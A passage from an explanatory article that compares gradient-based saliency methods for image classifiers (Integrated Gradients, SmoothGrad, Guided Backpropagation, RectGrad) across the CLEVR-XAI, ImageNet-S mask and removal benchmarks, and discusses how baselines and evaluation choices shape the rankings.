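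The scores show each method at its best, because Arras and colleagues chose the settings by testing them on the benchmark. For IG, the baseline mattered most. With a black image as the baseline, both of its scores fell to 0.27, below those of the plain gradient. SmoothGrad needed 300 noisy copies and a noise level of 5 per cent. With no more than 100 copies and at least 10 per cent noise, close to what its designers recommend, it would have been only slightly better than the plain gradient. A user with an ordinary photograph can't choose settings this way, because they don't know in advance which pixels the classifier relies on.

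They also tried ten ways of combining the colour channels and kept the best for each method and score. The best ones for mass accuracy square the values, which favours a few strong pixels over many weak ones. In the example with values of 8, 1 and 2, squaring raises the mass accuracy from 0.82 to 65/69, or 0.94, and leaves the rank accuracy at 0.5.

The grey surface gives IG a further advantage because IG's baseline, the average colour of the training images, is also grey. If the surface has a value of 0.50, the baseline 0.48 and an object 0.90, IG multiplies the average gradient by 0.02 for the surface and by 0.42 for the object. The object would then get 21 times as much attribution even if the average gradients were equal. In the experiment, 97 per cent of IG's attribution fell on some object in the scene, but only 71 per cent fell on the right one. The baseline contributes a lot to the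 97 per cent figure. The 71 per cent figure is more informative, because the baseline is the same whichever object the question is about.

Arras and colleagues discuss this effect for Gradient × Input and expect that the method would have done better with pixel values shifted to average zero. The same reasoning should apply to IG, whose two best baselines were grey.

### Can Guided Backpropagation pick out the right object?

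Guided Backpropagation's good result seems to contradict the tests in which its maps barely changed when the network's upper weights or the class changed. Arras and colleagues suspect that those tests, like ROAR, are too far removed from the network's actual predictions to compare methods precisely.

However, computing a classifier's map for a second class changes only the signal sent back from the output, whereas the question in CLEVR-XAI is part of the network's input. The question can switch units on for one location and off for another, and Guided Backpropagation blocks the signal at inactive units. Its maps can therefore follow the question without being sensitive to the answer. A useful further test would keep the image and question fixed and compare the maps for the answers "metal" and "rubber".

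In support of this explanation, Guided Backpropagation scored about 0.10 higher when Arras and colleagues applied its rule at every ReLU, including those that process the question, than when they applied it only in the convolutional layers. They also point out that an ordinary classifier detects all the important features in an image whichever class it chooses, so similar maps for different classes are not surprising.

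### Is the object the right answer?

Using an object as the answer key assumes that the network relied on it. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, because only the object shows its colour. The scores were 0.70 for IG, 0.64 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.49 for plain gradients, much the same as for all simple questions. They concede that, for questions about shape, the network might use the object's shadow, which their masks leave out.

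Photographs are much less reliable as a test. Arras and colleagues cite a classifier that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and another that saw a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. A correct map of the second prediction would highlight the landscape. Scoring maps against a mask drawn around the object would count this as a failure, and would give a better score to a map that ignored the landscape and happened to highlight an animal.

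In the earlier experiment with black squares, a mask of the photographed object would have marked entirely the wrong pixels. A mask can also be too large. If a network recognises a bird by its beak, a map that marks only the beak is right, but it overlaps little with a mask of the whole bird. Mass accuracy avoids the second problem because it doesn't penalise a map for leaving parts of the object unmarked.

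Even a region known to be irrelevant to the label can be an unreliable test of a saliency map. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the uninformative blocks in the BlockMNIST dataset. But the classifier's score may really respond to changes in those blocks, as it may for the random patch in the RectGrad experiments.

Despite these limits, masks give some indication of how diffuse a map is. Murphy and Shrestha measured the share of each map's positive attribution that fell inside the object masks of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. They left out photographs in which the object covered 2 per cent or less of the image.

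| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 48.8% | 42.1% |
| IG | 51.8% | 47.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Blur-IG | 56.6% | 52.4% |
| Guided IG | 57.9% | 51.4% |
| Reveal-IG | 59.6% | 55.5% |

Integrated Decision Gradients, a variant of IG that gives more weight to the part of the path where the score changes quickly, did best on ResNet-50, with 61.4 per cent. IG beats the plain gradient by only 3 points on that network and 5 on the transformer, while SmoothGrad beats it by 8 and 11.

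SmoothGrad also overlapped with the ImageNet-S masks more than IG did on all six networks tested by Myana and colleagues, three of them transformers. On ViT-Base, SmoothGrad scored 0.115 and IG scored 0.054. Yet IG beat SmoothGrad in every removal test on the same networks. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image, which reduces random specks. When the object is small, these specks fall mostly on the background, so reducing them improves a map's score against a mask whether or not the averaged signs are right.

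### Where the rankings conflict

Plain gradients come last in most of these tests, but the order of the other methods changes:

| Test | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| ROAR and KAR, CIFAR-10 | RectGrad, IG, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, plain gradient |
| CLEVR-XAI, mass | IG, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, plain gradient |
| CLEVR-XAI, rank | IG and Guided Backpropagation (equal), SmoothGrad, plain gradient |
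| CLEVR-XAI, mass, large targets | Plain gradient, IG and SmoothGrad (equal), Guided Backpropagation |
| Insertion minus deletion, absolute values | SmoothGrad, IG, plain gradient |
| Insertion minus deletion, positive values | IG, SmoothGrad, plain gradient |
| Share inside ImageNet-S masks | SmoothGrad, IG, plain gradient |

IG's lead over the plain gradient is the most consistent result. It holds for both networks in the Reveal-IG paper and for small and large images, and Murphy and Shrestha had no obvious stake in how the older methods ranked against each other. But the lead depends on the baseline, as IG's score of 0.27 with a black image on CLEVR-XAI shows. Gradient × Input did slightly better than IG in both retraining tests on CIFAR-10, where the pixel values ran from −1 to 1. Much of IG's gain there may come from multiplying by the pixel values rather than from integrating along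 the path. On CLEVR-XAI, where the values ran from 0 to 1, the multiplication alone made the plain gradient worse.

Whether SmoothGrad or IG is better depends mainly on what the user wants from the map. A user who wants to know roughly where the classifier is sensitive can ignore the signs, and SmoothGrad does well for this purpose. It is less suited to separating evidence for a class from evidence against it, because its signs describe the effect of brightening a pixel.

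The pattern partly carries over to vision transformers. In Murphy and Shrestha's insertion, deletion and mask tests, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and IG ranked in the same order on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50. But in the experiments of Nishankar and colleagues, IG's brightest pixel hit the object more often than the plain gradient's on ResNet-50 but not on ViT-B/16. Both results can be right, because a map's brightest pixel is a poor guide to the rest of the map. In Mehri and colleagues' deletion test on seven transformers, replacing Gradient × Input with IG helped much less than repairing the backward pass. On these networks, the choice between one gradient and many seems to matter less than how the network's divisions and multiplications distort the total.

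RectGrad's ranking is much less certain than IG's. CLEVR-XAI, the Reveal-IG tests and the comparisons by Myana and colleagues do not include RectGrad, so its place at the top of the table comes from a single classifier with 74.6 per cent accuracy. The CLEVR-XAI network uses ReLUs, so RectGrad could run on it unchanged. Comparing RectGrad's map with an IG map thresholded to the same sparsity would show whether blocking weak signals inside the network helps to find the right object, or whether most of the benefit comes from highlighting fewer pixels.
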